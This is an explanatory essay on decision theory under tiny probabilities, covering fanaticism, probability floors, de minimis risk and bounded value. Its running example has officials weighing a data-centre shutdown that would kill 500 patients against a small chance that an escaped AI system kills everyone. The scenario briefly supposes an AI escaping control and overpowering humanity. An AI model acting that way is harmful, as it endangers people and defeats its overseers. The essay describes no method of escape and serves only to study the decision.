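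Philosophers first used the Egyptology objection against the view that we should maximise average happiness, because on that view, whether a couple should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem. If adding the same amount of value to every outcome can change which option is better, then officials deciding whether to close a data centre may need to know how well the ancient Egyptians' lives went, even though nothing the officials do can affect those lives.

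Officials could avoid this by leaving out any value that they know their choice won't affect. But uncertainty about Egypt can still change the answer. Kosonen explains this in *Tiny probabilities of great value* with a distant planet, but an Egyptian village and small numbers work equally well. A safe option saves one life, and a risky one has a 20 per cent chance of saving nine. Nobody knows how many villagers had happy lives. There is a 20 per cent chance that none did, and a 10 per cent chance of each number from one to eight. By coincidence, the risky option succeeds exactly when the number is zero.

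| Total lives, including the village | Probability with the safe option | Probability with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Each number from 2 to 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

The columns differ only in that the risky option moves 10 per cent of the probability from a total of one life to a total of nine. That makes it better under stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Someone who would have chosen the safe option without thinking about Egypt must now choose the risky one. The same thing happens at smaller probabilities if there are more possible numbers of happy villagers, and a one in a million chance requires about a million possible numbers.

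The coincidence in this example is contrived, since people who need rescuing today have no connection with the village. Wilkinson's own version doesn't need the coincidence, but it requires extreme uncertainty about the past, modeled as a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For 500 patients and a chance of 1 in 20 trillion, the distribution he uses would put half of the probability more than 10^16 lives away from the central estimate, and no real official is that unsure about Egypt. Wilkinson grants that knowing some history may make the problem less serious, but finds it absurd that beliefs about Egypt could matter at all.

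The Indology objection concerns uncertainty about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt. Suppose officials are unsure enough about how good life was there that stochastic dominance makes a shutdown the better option. An archaeologist offers to find out exactly how good it was. Officials who reject fanaticism prefer the shutdown now, even though they know that, whatever the archaeologist finds, they will then leave the known value out of the comparison and no longer think the shutdown better. Wilkinson considers this even more absurd than fanaticism.

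### Everyone's chance of survival

Kowalczyk's argument for fanaticism uses a case closer to an emergency. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can try to reach one of them. The small island has one inhabitant, and the boat is certain to reach it. The large island has four, but the sea is calm enough to reach it only a third of the time.

Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. If the captain heads for the small island, each person has a 3 in 15 chance of being rescued. If the captain heads for the large one, each has a 4 in 15 chance (four-fifths of a third). Everyone has a better chance if the boat goes to the large island, so that seems the better choice. Kowalczyk then argues that it can't matter who is rescued, only how many. If so, heading for the large island is still better when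 the captain knows who is on which island.

The same reasoning favours the large island whenever that would save more people in expectation. Since each person is just choosing the better of two chances of survival, even people who usually ignore small probabilities can accept that step.

This is a good argument for the shutdown's break-even point in the running example. If we shuffled everyone on Earth at random, each person would have a 1 in 16 million chance of being one of the 500 patients. A shutdown that lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than that gives everyone a better chance of living. But the argument is about people who will either live or die, like those on the island, so it doesn't extend to the 10^16 future people, most of whom would never exist if the catastrophe happened. With only 8 billion people to save, the argument never supports a shutdown that lowers the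 probability of catastrophe by 1 in 20 trillion.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas argue that everyone must accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness, or one of two alternatives, though they don't defend fanaticism itself. Timidity means that, at some point, even a slight cut in the probability of a good outweighs any increase in its size. Non-transitivity means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Someone who rejects both alternatives will accept each exchange in the devil's series, or in one like it, and must conclude that the last ticket is better than the first.

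If V were large enough, a reckless official would rank a shutdown above 500 patients at any probability. The official would also have to prefer a tiny chance of an infinite good to any sure finite good, since the same chance of some huge finite good already beats it. So if humanity has any chance of one day creating infinitely many happy lives, that chance would matter more than all 8 billion people now alive. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that an infinite good is impossible. If they were reckless, they would still spend nearly everything looking for one instead of building a utopia. For now, the practical effect may be small, since keeping humanity alive helps in pursuing finite and infinite goods alike. But it would be odd to save people from an AI system mainly because their descendants might discover how to create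 infinite value.

A timid official has a different problem. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people, and the official thinks that no number of lives at 9.9 per cent would be better. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 per cent of the cases where it would have saved 1,000, and 999 in the rest. That is clearly an improvement. The next modification raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After a thousand modifications, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. The official must judge this final machine no better than the original, and so must reject at least one modification that multiplied the larger number by ten and saved one fewer person in the rare case.

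Timidity about harms may be worse. Suppose officials can stop only one of two AI systems. One has a 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people, and the other has a 0.99 per cent chance of killing vastly more. In some cases like this, officials who are timid about harms would think it no better to stop the second system, however many people it could kill.

Officials who give up transitivity can approve every exchange and still deny that the last option is better than the first. This lets them avoid both recklessness and timidity, but makes it hard to know what to do in an emergency. They could accept a series of changes to a shutdown plan, considering each an improvement, and end up with a plan they consider worse than the original. The plan they adopt might then depend on when they stopped making changes. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think readers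 could reasonably take the idea more seriously after seeing the problems with the alternatives.

Being unsure which of these views is right may not be enough to avoid fanaticism. Some philosophers think we should handle moral uncertainty like other uncertainty, by giving each theory a weight and maximising expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that, if we also respect any preference that all the theories share, our utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum. An official who was 99 per cent sure that fanaticism is false would then have to act like a fanatic when the stakes were high enough. This could equally be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty. Officials who followed only the theory they found most plausible would avoid the problem.

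### Contradictions from unlimited value

Some principles used to argue for fanaticism conflict with it, or with each other. The conflicts come from versions of the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands on heads. If that takes n flips, the game creates 2^n happy lives. There is a 1 in 2 chance of two lives, a 1 in 4 chance of four, a 1 in 8 chance of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so that total is infinite, although every possible result is finite.

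A fanatic will prefer playing this game to any finite number of lives. An improved version that always gives one extra life is obviously better, and it stochastically dominates the original. But the improved game always ends with some finite number of lives, and the fanatic would then rather play the original. So the fanatic prefers the improved game while knowing that, whatever its result, they will then prefer the original.

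This breaks a principle called negative reflection: if no possible answer to some question would make one option better than another, that option isn't better before we know the answer. Kosonen credits the result to Russell and to joint work by Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. The result is awkward for Wilkinson, because the Indology objection criticises opponents of fanaticism for much the same fault, namely preferring a shutdown that they would stop preferring whatever the archaeologist found.

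The fault can also cost the fanatic money. Suppose a fanatic holds the improved game and knows that, after seeing the result, they will pay $100 to swap it for the original. They can prevent this by paying $50 now to make the swap impossible. Paying makes sense because losing $50 is better than losing $100 and ending up with a worse game. But they would then be paying to keep something they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

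Russell's other result is about separability, the principle that what happens in distant places we can't affect should make no difference to which option is better. This is the idea behind the Egyptology objection. Suppose the same dime decides two St Petersburg games, one on Earth and one on a distant planet. If the dime first lands heads on flip n, each planet gets 2^n lives. Now replace each game with one that has the same probabilities but always gives one life fewer. Separability and stochastic dominance together imply that this makes things worse overall.

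But we can arrange the worse games by flipping a second coin. If it lands on heads, Earth gets one life and the other planet gets 2 × 2^n − 1 lives. If it lands on tails, the planets swap results. Each planet, considered alone, has exactly the probabilities of the worse game, but together they always get 2 × 2^n lives, as before. If only the total number of lives matters, this arrangement is no worse than the original one.

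| Coins | Two original games | Two worse games |
|---|---|---|
| Penny heads, dime heads on flip 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Penny heads, dime heads on flip 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Penny tails, dime heads on flip 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Penny tails, dime heads on flip 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

Defenders of fanaticism can limit separability to cases where the distant events are independent of our own options, or where the number of possible outcomes is finite. Both limits remove the contradiction and leave enough of the principle to argue for fanaticism. Kosonen worries that the reasons for accepting separability in those cases seem to apply to the excluded cases too, so the limits need their own justification. Russell is not persuaded by either argument for fanaticism that he examines, doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that "All of the consistent views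 that emerge are very strange."

No shutdown resembles a St Petersburg game. If V is fixed at 10^16 lives, the calculation has a finite number of outcomes and none of these contradictions arises. But the contradictions still weaken the claim that rationality requires us to accept fanaticism, and with it the claim that an official who refuses to trade 500 patients for a 1 in 20 trillion chance must be making a mistake.

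### Neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that there are two ways to reject fanaticism. One is anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality requires us to prefer some sure goods to any sufficiently small chance of a greater one. The other is to deny that rationality requires either preference.

Tarsney begins the case against anti-fanaticism by observing that real decisions rarely involve a tiny probability on its own. Humanity may have a substantial chance of extinction from AI, pandemics or nuclear war, and any one action changes that chance slightly. If the chance of extinction is 30 per cent and a shutdown lowers it by 1 in 20 trillion, neither extinction nor survival is improbable, but sacrificing 500 patients for that reduction seems just as fanatical as sacrificing them for a tiny probability. A consistent anti-fanatic therefore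 has to object to small changes in probability as well as to small probabilities.

Suppose an official rejects fanaticism by always preferring to save 500 more people over a 1 in 1,000 change in the probability of a disaster, however large the disaster. One of 1,000 lottery tickets will be drawn, and 500,500 people will survive whichever it is. Someone offers the official a trade in which 500 more people will survive if any ticket but the first is drawn, and 500,000 fewer will survive if the first is drawn. The official accepts, and then accepts the same trade for each of the other tickets in turn. By the end, every ticket has gained 500 survivors 999 times and lost 500,000 once, so 500,000 people will survive whichever ticket is drawn, 500 fewer than at the start. The official's preferences form a loop, because the official preferred the result of each trade to what came before it but prefers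 the starting position to the final one.

An anti-fanatic would have to accept circular preferences, deny that every outcome can be improved, or deny that a sure better outcome beats a sure worse one. Tarsney thinks circular preferences are a serious drawback but the least bad of the three, especially since the circle can be very long. Someone who ignores only changes in probability below 1 in 10^15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete it.

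Tarsney recommends the middle position to people who dislike fanaticism. On this view, officials may have no settled preference between 500 patients and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and either choice can be rational. Their earlier choices constrain the later ones. In the lottery, an official could accept 999 offers but would have to refuse the last, because accepting it would guarantee fewer survivors. Tarsney admits that the only reason he gives for preferring this position to fanaticism is that fanaticism is so counterintuitive. The position also gives little guidance to an official who has half an hour to choose and has never faced such a decision.

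### A better gamble and permission to kill

All of these arguments are about which outcomes and gambles are better. Kowalczyk says that his conclusion is about what is best, not what anyone ought to do. A version about what people ought to do would need a more controversial form of transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas are also not committed to the view that we should always choose the best option, and they set aside cases involving rights violations.

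The omission matters because most of the people in these examples only fail to save someone. Kowalczyk's captain leaves one islander to the volcano and tries to reach four others instead. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor could spend $2,000 to prevent a death from malaria but gives it to research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Neither of them causes the death, whereas officials who disable a hospital's computers cause the deaths of patients who would otherwise have lived. Someone could accept the whole case for fanaticism, agree that the shutdown is the better gamble, and still think officials have no right to take it.

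## Probability floors

A probability floor is a threshold below which a decision-maker treats a probability as zero, however much is at stake. Using a floor, which philosophers also call probability discounting, is one way to justify not acting on a 1 in 20 trillion chance of saving humanity. Unlike shrinkage, which lowers an estimate because it is unreliable, a floor can remove a risk from the calculation even when the estimate is known to be exactly right.

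With a probability floor, officials considering a shutdown could act on a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and ignore a 1 in a trillion chance, without having to guess how many people will live over the next billion years. But it would be hard to choose the threshold and to decide which probabilities to compare with it.

### Proposed thresholds

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a floor in 1714 to solve the St Petersburg game. In a translation that Kosonen quotes, he wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If the game pays dollars instead of lives, a player who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 1,000 counts only the first nine flips and values the game at about $9.

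Later writers proposed numbers. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that possibility. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances that a 47-year-old man and a 37-year-old man would die within a day, because that difference would not worry anyone.

In 2014, the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to, and that the threshold may vary between situations. Monton goes further in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that we should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, between the chances of getting 50 and 51 tails in a row with a fair coin.

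Buffon's threshold is 200 billion times higher than Monton's. Under Monton's floor, Pascal can refuse Bostrom's mugger, whose chance of delivering was 1 in 10 quadrillion, but the floor doesn't rule out a shutdown when p is 1 in 2 trillion. Buffon's floor rules out that shutdown, but it also rules out one when p is 1 in 20,000, even though that shutdown would save 40,000 people alive today in expectation and kill 500.

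Any exact threshold looks arbitrary. Beckstead and Thomas point out that every threshold either allows some objectionable gambles or rules out some acceptable ones. Someone who uses Monton's floor will still give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough one, which seems no more sensible than doing so for a slightly smaller chance.

Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague. We can tell tall people from short ones without a cut-off in millimetres, and the "reasonable likelihood" standard in the UK amendment works similarly. Monton also holds that the threshold is subjective within reason, so a floor of one half would be irrational but many lower ones would not. Kosonen finds this more plausible for a person's own preferences than for ethics. It would be odd for the patients' lives to depend on whether the official on duty has a floor of 1 in 10,000 or one in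 a billion.

### The risk or the difference made

Officials also have to decide whether to compare the floor with p or with the difference a shutdown makes, p × e. For the running example, the table gives the lowest p at which a shutdown passes both the floor and the expected-value test.

| Floor | Applied to | V = 8 billion | V = 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
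| 1 in a billion | p | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | Difference made | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | p | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Difference made | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A floor of one in a billion has no effect when V counts only people alive today, because the expected-value test already requires a higher probability. When V is 10^16, the same floor raises the required probability at least 2,000-fold. With a floor of 1 in 10,000, the required probability is the same however many future people V counts.

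When p is 1 in 5,000, the result under the higher floor of 1 in 10,000 depends on whether officials apply it to the risk itself or to the amount by which a shutdown reduces that risk. The risk is above the floor, so a floor on p allows a shutdown that saves 160,000 people in expectation. But the shutdown lowers the risk by only 1 in 50,000, so under a floor on the reduction, officials would leave the system running.

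A floor on how much a shutdown reduces the probability of catastrophe fits the worry about Pascalian reasoning better than a floor on the probability itself. As Tarsney argues, anti-fanatics must object to tiny changes in probability as well as tiny probabilities. With only a floor on the probability itself, officials could still sacrifice 500 patients for a tiny reduction in a large risk.

### What each version ignores

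Kosonen distinguishes several versions of probability discounting, which remove different things from the calculation:

- Naive discounting removes every outcome whose probability is below the floor, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
- Lexical discounting does the same, but uses the removed outcomes to break ties.
- State discounting removes improbable states of the world, such as the state in which a shutdown prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.
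- Stochastic discounting trims extreme values. If a plan has a 50 per cent chance of saving ten people and a 1 per cent chance of saving a million, a floor of 2 per cent makes the million count as only ten.
- Tail discounting lines up an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and removes a slice from each end, with each slice as probable as the floor.

Stochastic discounting comes in two forms. The absolutist form uses the total value of the final outcome, and the baseline form uses gains and losses compared with doing nothing. Tail discounting also has a baseline form.

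These versions can give different results for the same shutdown. Suppose again that p is 1 in 5,000, the floor is 1 in 10,000, V is 8 billion and nothing else threatens humanity.

| Version | What happens to the catastrophe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Naive or lexical | It stays, because it is above the floor with or without a shutdown | Shut down |
| State | The 1 in 50,000 chance that the shutdown prevents it disappears | Leave running |
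| Baseline stochastic | The 1 in 50,000 chance of a huge gain disappears | Leave running |
| Tail | Half of the original risk disappears, but the shutdown still reduces what is left | Shut down |

Naive discounting can also make a useless shutdown look excellent. If p is exactly 1 in 10,000 and the shutdown removes a millionth of the risk, it saves less than one life in expectation but pushes the risk just below the floor. Officials would therefore count 800,000 expected deaths if they left the system running and only the 500 patients if they closed the data centre.

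### Dividing one threat into many

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000, well above Buffon's floor. An official who opposes the shutdown lists twenty equally likely ways the AI system could kill everyone, such as by releasing a virus or starting a nuclear war. Each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so naive discounting removes them all. An official who favours the shutdown lists human extinction as a single outcome and keeps the whole risk, so the two officials reach opposite conclusions even though they agree about the evidence.

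Kosonen gives the example of dividing an asteroid strike by the hour, so that an impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 becomes a separate outcome. Grouping all outcomes with exactly the same value might not prevent this kind of division. Extinction on a Tuesday is slightly worse than extinction the next day, because everyone loses a day of life, so the rule could still divide a large risk of extinction into thousands of negligible ones.

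State discounting has the same problem, since one can describe states of the world in as much detail as one likes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable states cannot avoid depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Tail discounting avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the outcomes. If one splits extinction into twenty kinds, they all stay near the same place in the ranking, and discounting the tail removes the same total probability as before.

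### Plans that are never worse

Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a risk analyst comparing two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical with an extremely small chance of causing cancer. If that chance is below the floor and the analyst ignores it completely, the paints come out equally good, which is plainly wrong. The safer paint is never worse and might be better, so ignoring the risk violates the principle of statewise dominance.

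Lexical discounting passes this test because it uses the cancer risk as a tiebreaker, but it fails a slightly harder one adapted from an example by Kosonen. In the harder test, the floor is 3 per cent and a random number from 1 to 100 determines how many people each of two rescue plans saves.

| Number drawn | Chance | Plan A saves | Plan B saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 49% | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
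| 51 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 52–100 | 49% | 0 | 0 |

Plan B always saves at least as many people as plan A, and it saves 90 more if the number is 50. Both plans have less than a 3 per cent chance of saving 100 people, so lexical discounting removes that outcome from both. Plan A then has a 50 in 99 chance of saving ten people, which is worth 5.05 lives, while plan B has a 49 in 98 chance, which is worth 5. Plan A ranks higher under the rule because plan B's improvement moves some probability from saving ten people to saving 100, the outcome that the rule removes.

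State discounting can produce circular preferences instead. In one example, the floor is 2 per cent and another number is drawn at random from 1 to 100. Plan A saves 1,000 people if the number is 1 or 2, plan B always saves ten, and plan C saves 1,000 if the number is 1 and one person otherwise.

Plan A beats plan B because its 2 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is just large enough to count, and is worth 20 lives in expectation. Plan B beats plan C because plan C has only a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000, which is too small to count. Yet plan C beats plan A. These two plans do equally well on a 1 but differently on a 2, so the two results are separate states, each with a 1 per cent chance, and both are ignored. In the remaining states, plan C saves one person and plan A saves nobody.

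Officials could compare all three plans at once, which would rank plan B first. But then merely adding plan C would reverse their preference for plan A over plan B.

### Paying to lock in a bad plan

Stochastic and tail discounting avoid these violations of dominance. Their main weakness appears in decisions with more than one stage. A version of Kosonen's example with lives instead of dollars shows why this weakness matters for emergency planning.

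Suppose the floor is 2 per cent and an alarm has a 2 per cent chance of sounding. If it stays silent, the plan saves one person whatever officials have decided. If it sounds, officials can either do nothing, which saves nobody, or run a procedure that is equally likely to save one person or kill a million.

Before the alarm, the procedure has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, which officials ignore under stochastic discounting. Planning to run the procedure therefore seems better than planning to do nothing, because it raises the chance of saving one person from 98 to 99 per cent. After the alarm, the chance of a million deaths is 50 per cent, so officials would refuse to go ahead. Foreseeing this, they will accept a small loss now to lock in the procedure, although they could have stuck to the same plan without that loss.

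Philosophers say that preferences leading to such a payment are vulnerable to a money pump. Tail discounting with a floor of 1 per cent is vulnerable in the same case. Worse than the payment, the officials have also committed themselves to a coin toss that might kill a million people.

Nicholas Smith and Monton recommend judging related choices together instead of one at a time, which deals with some problems of this kind but not this one. Judged as a whole, the plan to run the procedure looks better, and sticking to it means going ahead after the alarm. Kosonen considers going ahead untenable because the number of deaths could be arbitrarily large.

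A better reply from defenders is that their opponents' view has similar problems. Monton notes that expected utility theory can also violate dominance, since it treats two options as equal if one is better only in a possible state with zero probability, such as a dart landing on one exact point. The fanatic in the St Petersburg case also paid $50 to keep something available for free. Money pumps are a serious problem for floors, but they don't show that unlimited expected value is any better.

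Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either produces circular preferences or leads to verdicts almost as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this problem.

### Ignored risks add up

In the earlier example of 10,000 equally alarming incidents, each has a p of 5 in a million, so under a floor of 1 in 10,000 officials would ignore all of them. Ordering a shutdown each time would kill 5 million patients and save about 40 million people in expectation. Each decision to ignore an incident looks reasonable under the floor, but together these decisions lose a net of about 35 million lives in expectation.

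Kosonen illustrates the problem with an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped. The operators of many defence systems could each try to stop it, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success, and together they would probably succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

The obvious remedy is to ask whether everyone facing such choices could together make a non-negligible difference. This works only if the risks are sufficiently independent. Suppose each of 10,000 incidents has a one in a million chance of ending in catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 100. But if each chance is one in a million only because officials doubt that any AI system could overpower humanity, and they are sure that all the systems involved would do so if they could,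 the chance of at least one catastrophe is still one in a million.

Considering everyone's choices together also makes an official's duty depend on what strangers do. The operator of an asteroid defence system should do nothing if there are no other systems, but should fire if there are thousands, even though the system's chance of success is the same. Kosonen also asks whose choices count, and how anyone could estimate the number of tiny risks that other people are ignoring. An official with half an hour to decide about a data centre couldn't make that estimate.

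### The patients can disappear too

A probability floor can exclude the deaths a shutdown would cause as easily as the deaths it might prevent. If a shutdown disrupted pharmacies, ambulances and emergency lines across a region of 50 million people, raising each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, about 500 people would die. But if officials ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 and applied this floor to each person separately, they would calculate zero expected deaths.

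By contrast, all 500 deaths count when the victims are among 50,000 hospital inpatients, because each patient's added risk is far above the floor. A person-by-person floor would encourage officials to choose shutdowns that spread the risk across many people, even if those shutdowns killed more of them.

In a similar case from Kosonen's thesis, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has a negligible chance of being hit, but the falling bullet will probably hit somebody. If each person ignores the risk, firing the gun counts as better for everyone, although it is obviously a bad idea.

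Kosonen concludes that anyone who uses a floor must reject the principle that an option is better if it gives every individual better prospects. Officials can still count the 500 deaths if they apply the floor to the region as a whole, where several hundred deaths are practically certain if people's risks are independent. But they then need a reason to add up risks across 50 million people and not across 10,000 AI incidents.

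### Tail discounting and extinction

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that a probability floor doesn't end the case for giving extinction risks priority over everything else. One reason is that the overall risk is not tiny. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, far above any proposed threshold.

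Tail discounting might still count the risk of extinction even if that risk were tiny. It ignores only the best and worst outcomes, and Kosonen thinks extinction may not be among them. The future could be full of suffering and worse than extinction, or it could be much better than extinction, and neither possibility seems negligible.

A probability floor that ignores the worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability can leave the case for a shutdown intact. Suppose humanity has a 5 per cent chance of extinction from all causes, and extinction is the worst possible outcome. A floor of 1 in 10,000 removes only 0.01 percentage points of that risk, leaving 4.99 per cent, and any further reduction still counts almost in full. If extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives and the shutdown lowers its probability by one in a trillion, the shutdown saves 10,000 lives in expectation, and officials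 should order it despite the floor.

Tail discounting would ignore the same AI system if nothing else threatened humanity. Officials using this rule might therefore have to find out how dangerous pandemics are before deciding whether to close a data centre, even if pandemics have nothing to do with the incident. The baseline version avoids this by counting only what the shutdown changes, and it would ignore a one in 10 trillion chance of a huge gain.

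Tail discounting can reduce V, however, because it removes the best futures if they are improbable enough. Perhaps humanity has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling other planets or creating digital minds. Kosonen calculates that there would still be 12 trillion future lives if humanity lasted another 87,000 years, and 140 trillion if it lasted a million, assuming a population of 11 billion and 80-year lives. With 12 trillion lives at stake, the break-even p for the shutdown is still only 1 in 2.4 billion.

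Kosonen also compares two ways of donating $10,000. Malaria nets would save about 2.5 lives, while AI safety work might lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. The AI donation saves more lives in expectation if more than 25 billion people will live in the far future, which requires humanity to last only another 265 years on average.

The strongest objection is that a 1 in 10 billion difference is small enough to ignore. Kosonen replies that donors together can do much more, since a billion dollars might lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's floor but below Buffon's. Kosonen argues that if we shouldn't add up donors' chances this way, then applying a floor would also mean letting the asteroid hit, and we should reject floors for that reason. This is a good defence of spending on AI safety, but it is less helpful to an official considering a shutdown, because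 each additional contribution to a shutdown results in another 500 deaths.

### De minimis risk in regulation

Regulators have long faced a practical version of this question. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. The philosopher Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) traces the term to a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The idea appeals to regulators partly because some American statutes demand absolute safety, which nobody can realistically achieve. Fiksel says this has made the statutes hard to interpret for low-level chronic risks.

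Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that the principle has no place in rational decision-making. They start from an article in which Martin Peterson rejects three ways of setting the threshold below which a risk can be ignored. One is to use a fixed number, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million, which is arbitrary. Another is to ignore any risk no higher than its natural level, which would excuse a dangerous exposure, such as to radon gas, just because it also occurs naturally.

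The third proposal is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a counterexample in which one substance raises the risk of death from almost zero to 0.5 per cent and another raises it from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Both kill the same number of people, but doctors can identify the victims of only the first. A regulator who ignored the second could, for the same reason, ignore most deaths from a hospital shutdown, since many of the patients were already seriously ill.

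Peterson settles for a vague threshold and suggests that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether the risk is negligible depends on how many people face it. Among today's 8 billion people, such a risk would probably kill nobody, but in a population of 10^20 it would kill about 100 million.

If the threshold depends on the number of people, regulators must decide which people to count. A town might reasonably ignore a risk that will probably kill none of its residents. But if every town ignores it, someone in the country will almost certainly die. Assessing the whole population avoids this problem, but the regulator would also have to consider future years and every other small risk people will face. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that anyone has enough information to do that.

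This also weakens the most practical argument for a floor, that it saves time. A town official can apply a local threshold quickly, but the result may be wrong. A global threshold requires so much calculation that it might be easier to compare costs and benefits directly.

Aven and Seif answered that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continued the dispute in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Aven and Seif have a point about routine decisions, because no office could investigate every conceivable risk. But a rule for deciding which risks to investigate is different from a rule for deciding whether 500 people should die, and officials are already investigating once an AI system has set off an alarm.

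Other defenders also ignore some risks but use a different test to decide which ones. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. On this view, we may treat the low credences as zero. For a shutdown, this works much like Kaczmarek's principle about outlandish outcomes.

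Another suggestion is to ignore possibilities one knows to be false. Kosonen objects that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Someone may know that their lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, and stop knowing it after the first five match. Officials who claim to know that an AI system can't kill everyone could likewise lose that knowledge when they confirm from the logs that it has escaped.

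Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, since one ticket has to win. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to this proposal in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, one of which extends their argument about local and global thresholds. Smith replies to all three in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and suggests ways to modify the theory. To apply Smith's test in an AI emergency, officials would have to judge how abnormal it would be for an escaped system to kill everyone, and they have no normal cases to compare it with.

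## Bounded value, risk aversion and stochastic dominance

Officials can count every probability, however small, without multiplying it by the full number of lives at stake. They could limit how much any loss can count, or give extra weight to bad outcomes. They could also stop maximising and rule out an option only when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some.

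### A limit on value

Bounded value is the view that the value of an outcome cannot exceed some finite limit, however many lives are involved. Suppose no loss can count for more than a million lives. In the running example, the deaths of 8 billion people then count as a million, so a shutdown is worth p × 0.1 × 1,000,000 lives. That exceeds 500 only if p is above 1 in 200. This threshold is the same when V is 10^16.

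But officials have to choose the limit, and the result depends on their choice. A limit of 100,000 lives raises the break-even probability to 1 in 20, while a limit of 8 billion brings it back to 1 in 1.6 million.

Kosonen points out that bounded value is the orthodox view in decision theory, because the usual axioms imply it. The conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rule out any prize so good that even the slightest chance of it beats a modest good that is certain. If value is unlimited, the St Petersburg game is such a prize, because even a one in a googol chance of playing it has infinite expected value. Officials therefore can't use that theorem to defend an expected-value rule with no limit on value.

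A limit on the value of money is easy to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who prefers a certain million dollars to a 1 in 10^100 chance of a blank cheque. This preference is reasonable because extra money does less and less for a person who already has plenty. Lives don't seem to work this way, since rescuing a third stranger matters just as much after two others have been rescued.

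The trouble is worst in large disasters. Under a strict limit of a million, losing 8 billion people is no worse than losing a million. A smoother scale, which lets every death count for something, could count a loss of x million lives as x/(x + 1) million. Then 500 deaths count as almost exactly 500, but 10 million count as about 909,000 and 8 billion as just under a million. Losing everyone is only 10 per cent worse than losing 10 million people. Officials who used this scale would rather accept a 90 per cent chance of human extinction, with no deaths otherwise, than 10 million certain deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this extreme risk-seeking near the lower bound, which is odd in a rule meant to discourage reckless gambles.

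Past disasters can also change the answer. If a pandemic had already killed 10 million people and officials included them in the total, the 500 patients would count as about four lives, and the break-even probability would fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,200. Officials could count only the losses from the present decision, but they would have to define where one decision ends. Ten thousand shutdowns that together kill 5 million patients count as 5 million deaths if officials assess each shutdown separately, but as fewer than a million if they assess them all as one policy.

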